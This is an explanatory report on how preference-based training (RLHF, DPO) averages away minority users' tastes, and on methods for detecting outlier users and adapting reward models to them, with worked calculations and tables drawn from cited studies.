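# Serving users outside the majority: detecting and adapting to them, or training for the worst-served group

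## Why average training misses some people, and two ways to reach them

Developers shape how AI assistants behave largely by asking people which of two responses they prefer. They pool many thousands of these judgments and train a language model to write the kind of response people tend to choose. This works well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where they disagree, the pooled judgments reflect the preferences of a sort of average person, so the assistant may not suit someone with uncommon tastes or values.

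Researchers have proposed two broad ways to serve people whom ordinary training misses. In the first, the system tries to detect during use that a person differs from the majority, then adapts to that person. The second trains a single model for everyone, but changes the training so that the model works as well as possible for the people it serves worst.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a human annotator picks the better one, and the developers train a second model, called the reward model, on these choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would like the response.

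Annotators supply choices, while the reward model has to return scores. The standard link between the two is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as it can, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

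loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected one scores higher. It includes no information about who made the choice.

Next the developers tune the language model itself, which in this role has the name "policy", to write responses that score highly. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

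where π is the policy, π₀ is the model before tuning, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

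Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Running this backwards, one can read a reward off any policy. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison of two responses to that prompt. So the developers can put the ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

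loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

Direct preference optimization is simpler to run than RLHF. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. But the method still applies the same formula to everyone's comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it inherits RLHF's problem of whose preferences count.

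### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that picks A over B nine times in ten, and 20% from a group that picks A two times in ten. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so the reward model learns to predict 76% for everybody, which matches neither group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the general case, in which pooled training learns an average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

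Tuning the policy can then magnify the majority's advantage. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the example of annotators of whom 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. The reward gap between the two styles is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and tuning multiplies the odds of the direct answer by exp(0.41/β). If β is 0.1 and the two styles were equally likely to begin with, the tuned policy gives the direct answer 98% of the time, so the annotators who prefer caveats get them only 2% of the time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point that tuning can magnify reward gaps. They add that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, which in this example would remove the 40%'s preference from the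 data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data and an unconstrained score for every response, ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives, so with more than two responses, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, C, B and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, while C beats A 40% of the time and B always, for an average of 70%. C, the minority's favourite, therefore wins. Without B, A would win. Pooling preferences can thus sometimes favour a minority, and whether it does can depend on which other responses the annotators saw.

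Borda count doesn't measure how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Low-income students lose much more from this than the majority gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing the information makes 80% of students worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by twenty units each. Showing it is then better on average by 3.2 units per student, but it still loses four comparisons in five. More data of the same kind would not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method can learn to rank responses by their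 average reward across types of user.

### How far a minority falls

In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect on simulated annotators. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users, one that wanted responses an elementary school student could easily understand and one that wanted responses only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column below averages the two results, weighted by group size, and is calculated from their figures.

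| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority has occurred by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. There the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance, and at higher ratios it tends to predict the opposite of what they choose, as one would expect when two groups want opposite things. Average accuracy over all users is nearly the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only that average would not have noticed the problem.

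The harm also appeared in the policy. In a smaller experiment with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. After ordinary RLHF, the model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short, even though a review can easily be both.

The same paper contains an impossibility theorem about the group whose preferences are furthest from the others'. A policy tuned on one pooled reward model must fall short of the policy that would suit this group best, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the text, that the data are unlimited, and that a single group is the most distant. Because the shortfall remains even with unlimited data, collecting more comparisons in the same proportions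 cannot close it. The "minority" here is defined by the distance of its preferences, so it need not be small. Real reward models are not linear in fixed features, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the gap than for predicting its size.

Later measurements point the same way. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary pooled reward model on two sets of simulated users. The model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices and 56.7% of the minority's in one set, and 78.8% and 31.5% in the other. *PAFO* also found that personalised reward models favour common preferences. The gaps look smaller for real people. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose reward model, Tülu 3, on participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries. It matched 68.8% of Canadian participants'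 choices and 51.6% of Mexican participants', which is still a difference of 17 points. Real nationalities share most of their tastes, whereas the simulated groups were often designed to have opposed ones.

### Four reasons a person may be badly served

We cannot determine the cause of the 51.6% figure from the number alone. The Mexican participants may have different preferences from the people whose comparisons trained the model, or they may have chosen almost at random. When a model serves someone badly, there are at least four possible explanations, and they require different remedies.

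The person may disagree with the majority. This is the averaging effect, and it depends on each group's share of the data. A group that supplies 5% of ten million comparisons has provided plenty of evidence about its preferences, but training can still favor the majority's choice in nearly every pair where the two disagree.

Another possible cause is too little data from the person and people like them. A pooled model can still serve someone who agrees with everyone else, but it needs examples of an unusual preference to learn it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that data from one user may not help a model learn what another values. The evidence from the Mexican participants is mixed. When Oh and colleagues trained an older and smaller reward model further on these participants' comparisons, its accuracy rose from 51.6% to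 60.9%, and to 67.7% with their method of selecting and weighting the data. So some of its errors came from real preferences it had not seen. But Tülu 3 barely improved under the same treatment, reaching 53.6% at best.

A third possibility is that the person's answers are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They argue that in many such cases the annotator has no preference at all, rather than an unusual one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons (59% where the original preference was slight, 74% where it was strong). If people make each choice with 80% reliability, they agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² =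 68% of the time, which puts a rough ceiling of about 80% on any reward model's accuracy. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that accuracies in the sixties should be compared with 80% rather than 100%. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

Pooled data cannot distinguish annotators who are inconsistent from annotators who disagree with each other. If A and B each win half the time, the annotators may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator is not enough to tell these cases apart, but two can be, under mild conditions.

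Finally, the data may not include anyone like the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alignment dataset built by more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, but 89.1% of the annotators were male and their median age was 26. Many other preference judgments come from very small pools of annotators, some inside the developer's own organisation. The candidate responses can have gaps too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) draws on survey research to argue that the choice of these responses strongly affects what a dataset can reveal. An annotator who likes neither response still has to pick one, and that choice gives little information about what they wanted.

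### Outliers, minorities and the worst-served

An outlier user is a person whose preferences the trained reward model predicts badly because few or no people in its data share them. A minority group is a set of people with similar preferences who supply a small share of the training data. The worst-served group is the group with the lowest reward, or the highest loss, under the current model.

The three often coincide, as they do at 10:1 in the table above, but not always. A small minority whose tastes mostly match the majority's has no outliers. Someone with a combination of tastes that nobody shares is an outlier who belongs to no group, so no group average will show that the model serves them badly. Oh and colleagues warn that grouping people by country can hide internal minorities of this kind, so a Canadian with unusual views can be an outlier inside a group that the reward model predicts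 well. The worst-served group isn't always small. At 1:1 the two simulated groups were the same size, and the one in the "majority" column did worse. Which group is worst served can also change during training as the model changes. A person who answers at random is not an outlier in this sense, although the prediction errors look much the same.

### The two designs

Detect-then-respond estimates whether a user is an outlier and, if so, changes the system's behaviour for that user. It works while the system is in use and needs some evidence about the individual. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes one way to make this estimate. It treats each type of person as having their own reward function and trains a single model to infer a new user's function from a few of their comparisons. The change in behaviour can range from asking the user a question to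 scoring responses with a reward model fitted to that person. Users the system does not flag get the ordinary policy.

Worst-group training optimises the result for the worst-served group instead of the average. Developers divide the training data into groups, by known traits or by clustering annotators who make similar choices, and focus training on whichever group currently has the lowest reward or the highest loss. Chakraborty and colleagues use the max-min objective, which selects the policy whose lowest group reward is highest. Developers use the groups only during training. Every user then receives the same policy, so the system doesn't need to know who is asking.

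## How a system can tell that a user's preferences lie outside what it has learned

A detect-then-respond system has to judge, from the little it knows about a user, whether its reward model fits them. It could use several signals, which need different data. Most of these signals are also affected by things other than unusual preferences, such as a short history or careless answers.

### Errors on the user's own comparisons

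The most direct signal is how often the reward model correctly predicts the user's choices. The system takes pairs of responses between which the user has already chosen, scores both responses in each pair, and computes how often the user's pick got the higher score. It can also average the Bradley-Terry loss, which counts confident mistakes more heavily. A pick to which the model gave a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.8 for a pick given a 45% chance.

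This signal matches the definition of an outlier. The difficulty is the number of comparisons it takes. In the 10:1 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the pooled reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. Suppose a system wants to work out which of the two groups a new user belongs to, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. An efficient method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running total of evidence and stops as soon as the total is decisive:

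- a wrong prediction adds log(0.58/0.284) = 0.71
- a correct prediction subtracts log(0.716/0.42) = 0.53
- the test flags the user at +log(0.95/0.05) = +2.94 and clears the user at −2.94

For a minority user, the total rises by an average of 0.58 × 0.71 − 0.42 × 0.53 = 0.19 per comparison. When the test stops, the total averages 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. The test therefore needs about 2.65/0.19 = 14 comparisons for a minority user, and about 15 for a majority user. It can flag a user after as few as five comparisons if all five predictions are wrong.

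The test needs 14 comparisons from each user. The average participant in PRISM supplies slightly more, but only by rating responses throughout each conversation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per participant, which yielded about 18 comparisons. A system that asked for one comparison per conversation would need 14 conversations.

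The calculation also assumes that, given the user's group, predictions are independent and equally likely to be right. This is probably false, because comparisons from one conversation share a topic and a mood. If the correlation within a conversation were 0.3 (an invented figure), 18 comparisons in 5.7 conversations would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The same test would need about 41 comparisons with the narrower gap that Oh and colleagues found between Canadian and Mexican participants, 68.8% against 51.6%.

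A system could collect evidence faster from ordinary clicks, though clicks are noisier. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, used clicks on suggested queries to train a reward model at ByteDance. They observed that users tend to click the first suggestion, so they kept only cases where someone clicked a later one.

### How many flags are right

When outliers are rare, a test with a 5% error rate can still flag mostly the wrong users. If 100 of 1,100 users are outliers (one in eleven, the minority's share in the 10:1 experiment), the test flags 95 outliers and 50 other users, so about 66% of its flags are correct. If 100 of 10,000 users are outliers, it flags 95 outliers and 495 other users, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

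If the developers make the test stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 0.5% of ordinary users, the share of correct flags in the second population goes back up to 66%. But an outlier then has to supply about 25 comparisons before the test flags them. How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the system does next, since an unnecessary question harms a user less than an unsuitable reward model.

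The test also has no category for people who answer at random. The reward model correctly predicts their choices half the time, which is closer to the minority's 42% than to the majority's 71.6%, so the test would flag about four in five of them. Repeating a few comparisons would help distinguish them from minority users, but would leave the system fewer questions for learning something new.

### Agreement with the majority

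Another approach compares the user with other people instead of using a reward model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, took datasets in which several users had judged the same pairs of responses, found the majority's choice for each pair, and computed how often each user agreed with it. They classify anyone below 50% as a minority user, because choosing at random would produce more agreement with the majority.

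| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 33–93% |

PersonalLLM, which uses eight existing reward models as simulated users, is the only one of the three datasets with a user below the threshold. Its User 8 agrees with the majority 33% of the time. The TL;DR data come from human annotators choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used the five who had contributed the most judgments. At least one of the five disagreed with the majority on about half of the comparisons, yet nobody was regularly in the minority, because different people dissented on different comparisons. Five people can't show how common outliers are, especially when they were selected this way. But the result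 suggests that frequent disagreement in a dataset is weak evidence that it contains outliers.

The test flags no one in P-SOUPS, even though P-SOUPS assigns its users opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, so a single model cannot suit them all. When a population splits evenly, the majority's choice is close to random, and everyone agrees with it about half the time. The test can also never flag everybody, because at least half of the voters agree with the majority on each comparison, so average agreement cannot fall below 50%.

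The fixed threshold also misses people who differ from the majority without opposing it. A user who agreed with the majority 55% of the time would not be flagged, even if other users agreed 85% of the time. With few comparisons, the result is unreliable. Someone who answers 20 at random has a 41% chance of scoring below half.

The main practical obstacle is that the test needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. That is easy to arrange in a survey, but an assistant writes new text for nearly every prompt, so most of its responses have no majority vote. The system could use the pooled reward model's prediction instead, but it would then be measuring that model's errors on the user's own comparisons again.

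### Distance from every known type of user

Some personalised reward models learn a small number of preference types and describe each user as a mixture of them. A natural way to find outliers is to look for users who are far from every type.

Variational Reward Factorization, the method of Lee and colleagues, shows how this could work and why it may not. It learns between 8 and 12 types, each with its own reward function. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns comparisons into numbers, places the user in the same space as the types. Users and types each have a centre μ and a spread σ along every one of the space's D dimensions. The squared distance between user u and type k is

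distance² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D.

The method then turns the distances into weights that add up to one. Type k gets a weight proportional to exp(−distance²/τ), where τ is a constant. The user's reward for a response is the weighted average of the types' rewards.

The conversion to weights discards the information that would identify an outlier. Suppose the model has learned two types and τ is 1. A user at squared distances of 1 and 2 gets weights of 73% and 27%. A user at squared distances of 101 and 102 gets the same weights, because only the difference between the distances counts. The second user is far from both types, but the model treats them as an ordinary mixture of the two. To detect outliers, a developer would have to look at the smallest distance before the conversion.

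That distance may be misleading too. During training, Lee and colleagues add a penalty that draws users towards the known types. The penalty helps on average, since accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 60.8% without it. But they warn that too strong a penalty can suppress information specific to the user, which could hurt outliers most.

Mixing known types also limits which preferences the model can represent. The weights are never negative, so if every type scores response A above response B, the model predicts that every user prefers A. It will keep making this error for someone who prefers B, however many comparisons they supply. Such errors lower the hit rate, which is a reason to keep measuring it after the system has placed the user among the known types.

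### Uncertainty about the user's position

A further candidate is the system's own uncertainty about the user. *Variational preference learning*, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, takes a few of a user's comparisons (two to eight in their language experiments) and returns a bell-shaped probability distribution over a hidden vector z, which stands for the user's preferences. The centre of the distribution is the best guess, and its variance measures how uncertain the guess is. The reward model then takes z as an input alongside the prompt and response. Training maximises

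average log P(choice | z) − weight × KL(distribution for this user ‖ standard distribution).

The first term rewards values of z that help predict the user's choices. The second keeps each user's distribution close to a common starting point unless the comparisons justify moving it.

A version built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of the choices made by simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, compared with 49.8% for a pooled reward model. It still beat earlier methods when the experimenters reversed a quarter of the user's answers. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, it did no better than the pooled model.

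A system that can measure its uncertainty about a user can choose questions to reduce it. In one of the test datasets, two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, and disagree only about cats and dogs. Asking a user to compare birds with rabbits therefore doesn't help identify their type, but a single question comparing cats with dogs is enough. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty about z. In simulated robot-control tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. They think the technique could also work for language models, and suggest that a model might decline to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty.

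High variance indicates that the system hasn't yet learned a user's preferences, which doesn't mean that those preferences are unusual. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) took a user's comparisons, reversed every answer to create a person with exactly opposite tastes, and gave both sets to a trained encoder. The centre of the distribution changed sign, while the variance stayed about the same. So the variance could not distinguish the two people, even if one had typical tastes and the other had tastes nobody else shared.

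Kim and Kim also found that the method can stop using z, a failure known as posterior collapse. On a dataset with four simulated types of user, no dimension of z varied noticeably between users at any of three penalty weights, with either of two language models. Accuracy with the smaller model was 57.0%, against 57.1% for a pooled reward model. In a collapsed model, every user has nearly the same position and variance, so neither can be used for detection. The method does not always collapse, since Poddar and colleagues had obtained 61.5% with four types, against 53.5% for the pooled model. Kim and Kim attribute collapse to noisy comparisons and to reward models powerful enough to explain most choices without z. Their own method trains the encoder to give users with opposite preferences opposite centres and equal variances. It avoided collapse in every setting and reached 61.6% with the smaller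 model.

### Why a consistent outlier can look certain

Variational Reward Factorization calculates uncertainty in a way that makes the problem easy to see. The encoder turns each of the user's answers, on its own, into a centre μ_i and a variance σ_i². The method then combines them:

μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

The centre is an average that gives more weight to the more informative answers. The variance is one divided by a sum of positive terms, so it shrinks with each added answer, whatever the answers are. If every answer has a variance of 1, σ_u² is 1 after one answer, 0.2 after five and 0.05 after twenty. Someone who consistently chooses responses that nobody in the training data liked will therefore have the same variance after twenty comparisons, 0.05, as someone with the most common tastes.

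Conflict between answers doesn't change the variance either. Ten answers centred at +3 give the same variance as five at +3 and five at −3, although the combined centre is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Lee and colleagues want σ_u to reflect varied preferences as well as scarce data, and they illustrate this with four PRISM participants. If all answers were equally informative, σ_u would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. Multiplying σ_u by that square root therefore gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty of a single answer. The last column adds this estimate to their data.

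| Participant | Answers | Preferences | σ_u | Implied uncertainty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | consistent | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | consistent | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| C | 10 | spread over five types | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| D | 10 | split between two types | 0.36 | 1.1 |

Most of the difference in uncertainty between A and B comes from the number of answers. C and D gave the same number, so under the formula C's uncertainty can only be higher because the encoder rated C's answers as individually less informative. D's uncertainty is almost the same as A's, even though A's answers are consistent and D's are split evenly between two types.

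Lee and colleagues also report results by level of uncertainty, sorting PRISM participants not seen in training into low, middle and high bands of σ_u. In all three bands, their method predicted choices more accurately than the pooled model and the other personalised methods in the comparison (they left out one with unstable results). The same was true on PersonalLLM and TL;DR. Over all new PRISM participants the gain was small, 61.6% against 60.2% for the pooled model. This is good evidence that the method works for users about whom it has little information, but it doesn't test whether σ_u finds outliers, because the bands mostly sort people by how much information the system has about them. The method's lead over the next best method was also largest, at 1.9%, when it had just one comparison from the user. With so little information, it has to rely on what a new user has in common with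 known types, which is least for an outlier.

A small variance combined with poor predictions is more informative than either alone. It means the system has enough answers to place the user, but the placement doesn't predict the user's answers well. People who answer at random produce the same combination, so the system would still need to repeat some questions to tell the two cases apart.

### What users say about themselves

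Users can also state their preferences. One sentence such as "give me the answer without caveats" tells the system what it might otherwise need a dozen comparisons to infer, and the system can use it from the first conversation. Stating a preference also takes less effort than rating pairs of responses, which Kim and Kim concede users may find burdensome and unnecessary. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used such statements to grade responses. A language model read each participant's profile, including their stated preferences and values, and judged which of two responses suited that person better.

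When users say what they want, they can't know whether the reward model has learned it, but the system can check. It could write one response that follows the instruction and one that ignores it, then compare the reward model's scores. If the response that ignores the instruction scores higher, the reward model is a bad fit for this user on this point.

The method fails for people who say nothing, who may include many who have never seen the assistant behave differently and don't know that it could. It also covers only preferences that people can put into words. Some people may describe a preference they don't act on. Dong and colleagues also cite survey research showing that people give less stable answers on subjects where they hold no strong attitude.

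### Unusual people and unusual text

Developers already use out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike a reward model's training data. Most of these look at the text. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues use an energy score, a number computed from a model's outputs that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, to find examples that the reward model may misjudge. The developers then collect new feedback on those examples. At ByteDance, Yin and colleagues had their reward model return a centre and a variance for every suggested query. They also penalised text to which a reference language model assigned low probability, to keep the policy away from suggestions the reward model could not score accurately.

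Neither method uses a user's past choices as evidence of their tastes. A text detector will not flag a user who always prefers the blunter of two ordinary answers, because both answers resemble the training data, but it may flag every question that a user with common tastes asks about an obscure dialect. A developer who relied on such a detector to find badly served users would mostly find unusual topics.

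The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues is better suited to detection. It estimates a range of scores for each response, and the range is wide where annotators disagree. A system can use these ranges to identify the subjects on which people disagree, and so which questions are worth asking. But as Poddar and colleagues point out, the method cannot determine which side a particular user is on.

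### Grey sheep in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. It works badly for "grey sheep", users whose tastes match no cluster of other users. *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering* presumes that some users whom collaborative filtering serves badly belong to a small community with unusual preferences. In this report's terms, they would be a minority group as well as outliers.

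*GTMedoids* (Boualaoui, Zellou and Ajallouda, 2026) divides the detection methods into two families. The first identifies grey sheep as statistical outliers in the distribution of ratings or of similarities between users. These methods also flag people who have rated very little, and can flag users who happen to be close to a grey sheep. The second clusters users by similarity and looks for those who don't fit. This takes a lot of computation when it covers everyone, and it tends to put all the grey sheep into one leftover cluster, which hides how unusual each one is.

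GTMedoids combines the majority test with clustering. It labels each film as liked or disliked by the majority of its raters, counts how often each user agrees, and keeps as candidates those who agree less often than average. It then clusters the candidates, using a distance that accounts for both likes and dislikes. It gives higher weights to large clusters whose members are close together, and classifies the users in low-weight clusters as grey sheep.

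Unlike a fixed 50% threshold, using the average makes someone who agrees with the majority 55% of the time a candidate when others agree 85% of the time. But some users must fall below the average unless everyone agrees with the majority equally often. The threshold for clusters is also never lower than the average cluster weight, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. GTMedoids will therefore find grey sheep in practically any population, including one where everybody is well served. It can rank users by how unusual they are, but it can't establish that any of them is an outlier.

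Boualaoui and colleagues report that it detected grey sheep better than earlier methods on two sets of film ratings, MovieLens 100K and FilmTrust. *Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems* (Zheng, 2025) compared 12 outlier-detection methods on film ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo. Two of its three ways of describing a user relied on statistics about the user's similarity to other users. The third used latent factors, a short list of numbers that the system learns from the ratings to summarise a person's tastes. Using latent factors consistently identified more grey sheep. This is encouraging for language models, because the vector z in variational preference learning is a similar kind of summary.

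A detector that flags more users as grey sheep isn't necessarily more accurate, however. No public dataset records who the grey sheep are, so Boualaoui and colleagues check whether the recommender's prediction error is higher for the flagged users and whether its average error falls once they are removed. A user who rates films at random would meet these criteria as easily as one with rare tastes. Experiments with simulated users avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who the outliers are.

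## What a system can do for a user it has detected

A flag indicates that the reward model fits a user badly, but not what the user would like instead. To find out, the system can ask questions, adjust a shared reward model, use data from similar users or train a model for that person alone. It can also tell the user that it can't predict their preference and let them choose. These options differ in how much data they need and whether they can represent a preference that nobody in the training data had.

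| Response | Comparisons needed from the user | Can it represent a preference no training user had? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | up to about 20 | yes, if the user can answer in words |
| Re-weight shared reward functions | about 10–30 | only as a new mixture of what the functions measure |
| Borrow from similar users | about 8–16 | no |
| Train a separate reward model | over 500 | yes |
| Offer a choice | none | yes, if one of the options suits the user |

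### Asking a few questions

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that N comparisons can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, because each comparison has two possible answers. Ten comparisons could in theory separate 1,024 kinds, but only if the system chooses them well.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores every response on a handful of qualities and estimates how much weight the user gives to each. Like Poddar and colleagues' system, it asks questions that address what it is least sure about. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

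With this method, the system can only ask about qualities it already measures. If it asks an open question instead, the user can name something that no annotator ever cared about, and a capable language model can follow the instruction without any change to the reward model.

In one test, however, written preferences worked less well than comparisons. PRISM participants had written instructions for their ideal assistant, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave these to a language model. A simulated judge preferred the resulting responses to ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. Their own method reached 76.7% with five comparisons from each simulated user, and 80.2% with ten. The models were small, and larger ones probably follow written instructions better.

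### Re-weighting shared reward functions

The qualities in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues are themselves reward functions. Reward factorisation gives every user the same K functions, φ₁ to φ_K, and a personal weight for each:

r_u(response) = w₁φ₁(response) + w₂φ₂(response) + … + w_Kφ_K(response).

The system learns the functions from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is reliable even with little data. Shenfeld and colleagues use 10 to 20 comparisons per user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that 30 were enough for simulated users.

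Suppose φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures warmth. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and 1 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, so the model predicts they will choose A 73% of the time. Weights of 0.5 and 2 reverse the rewards, and the prediction becomes 73% for B. A user who dislikes short answers might have weights of −1 and 1. Then A gets −2, B gets 1, and the model predicts they will choose B 95% of the time. The model can make this prediction even if nobody in the training data disliked brevity.

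Suppose a user wants answers in their regional dialect, which neither function measures. Two responses that are equally brief and equally warm get the same reward whatever the weights are, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons the user supplies. This user's reward function lies outside the span of the learned functions (the set of all their weighted sums). If the dialect responses in the user's comparisons happened to be warmer, fitting would raise the weight on warmth, and the model would wrongly favour warm answers in standard language.

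The limit is tighter when weights cannot be negative, as in the mixtures of types described in the previous section. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With a single shared function, an earlier method with non-negative weights predicted 50.9% of choices, close to chance, while the paper's own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. The earlier method caught up once it had two functions, because one could then be the reverse of the other. Allowing negative weights can therefore accommodate a person whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's without adding a second function.

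Non-negative weights work well when the rare preference is already in the training data. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. They tested it on simulated users, most of whom wanted longer summaries while a minority wanted shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted 91.6% of these users' choices.

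How much the functions cover depends on who supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on a reward model's error for people outside the training data. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each annotator provides. For a fixed budget, it is lowest when as many different people as possible judge one comparison each. The training data also has to record who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues found that re-weighting the features of an ordinary pooled reward model did not improve its predictions of new users' choices.

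Adding functions widens the span, but each one adds a weight that the system has to estimate for every user. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six functions. But they averaged over all users, and a function that matters to one person in a hundred would barely affect that average.

### Re-weighting with real people

Most of these results come from simulated users. Eldagla and colleagues looked for the same benefit in real people's choices, using PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, then tested the effect of removing the deviation. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They found no reliable benefit from the deviation on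 PRISM either.

They then fitted deviations for 60 new users, with 5 to 50 comparisons each. This was never more accurate than using the shared weights for everyone, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. But the method can find strong personal preferences when they exist. After the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

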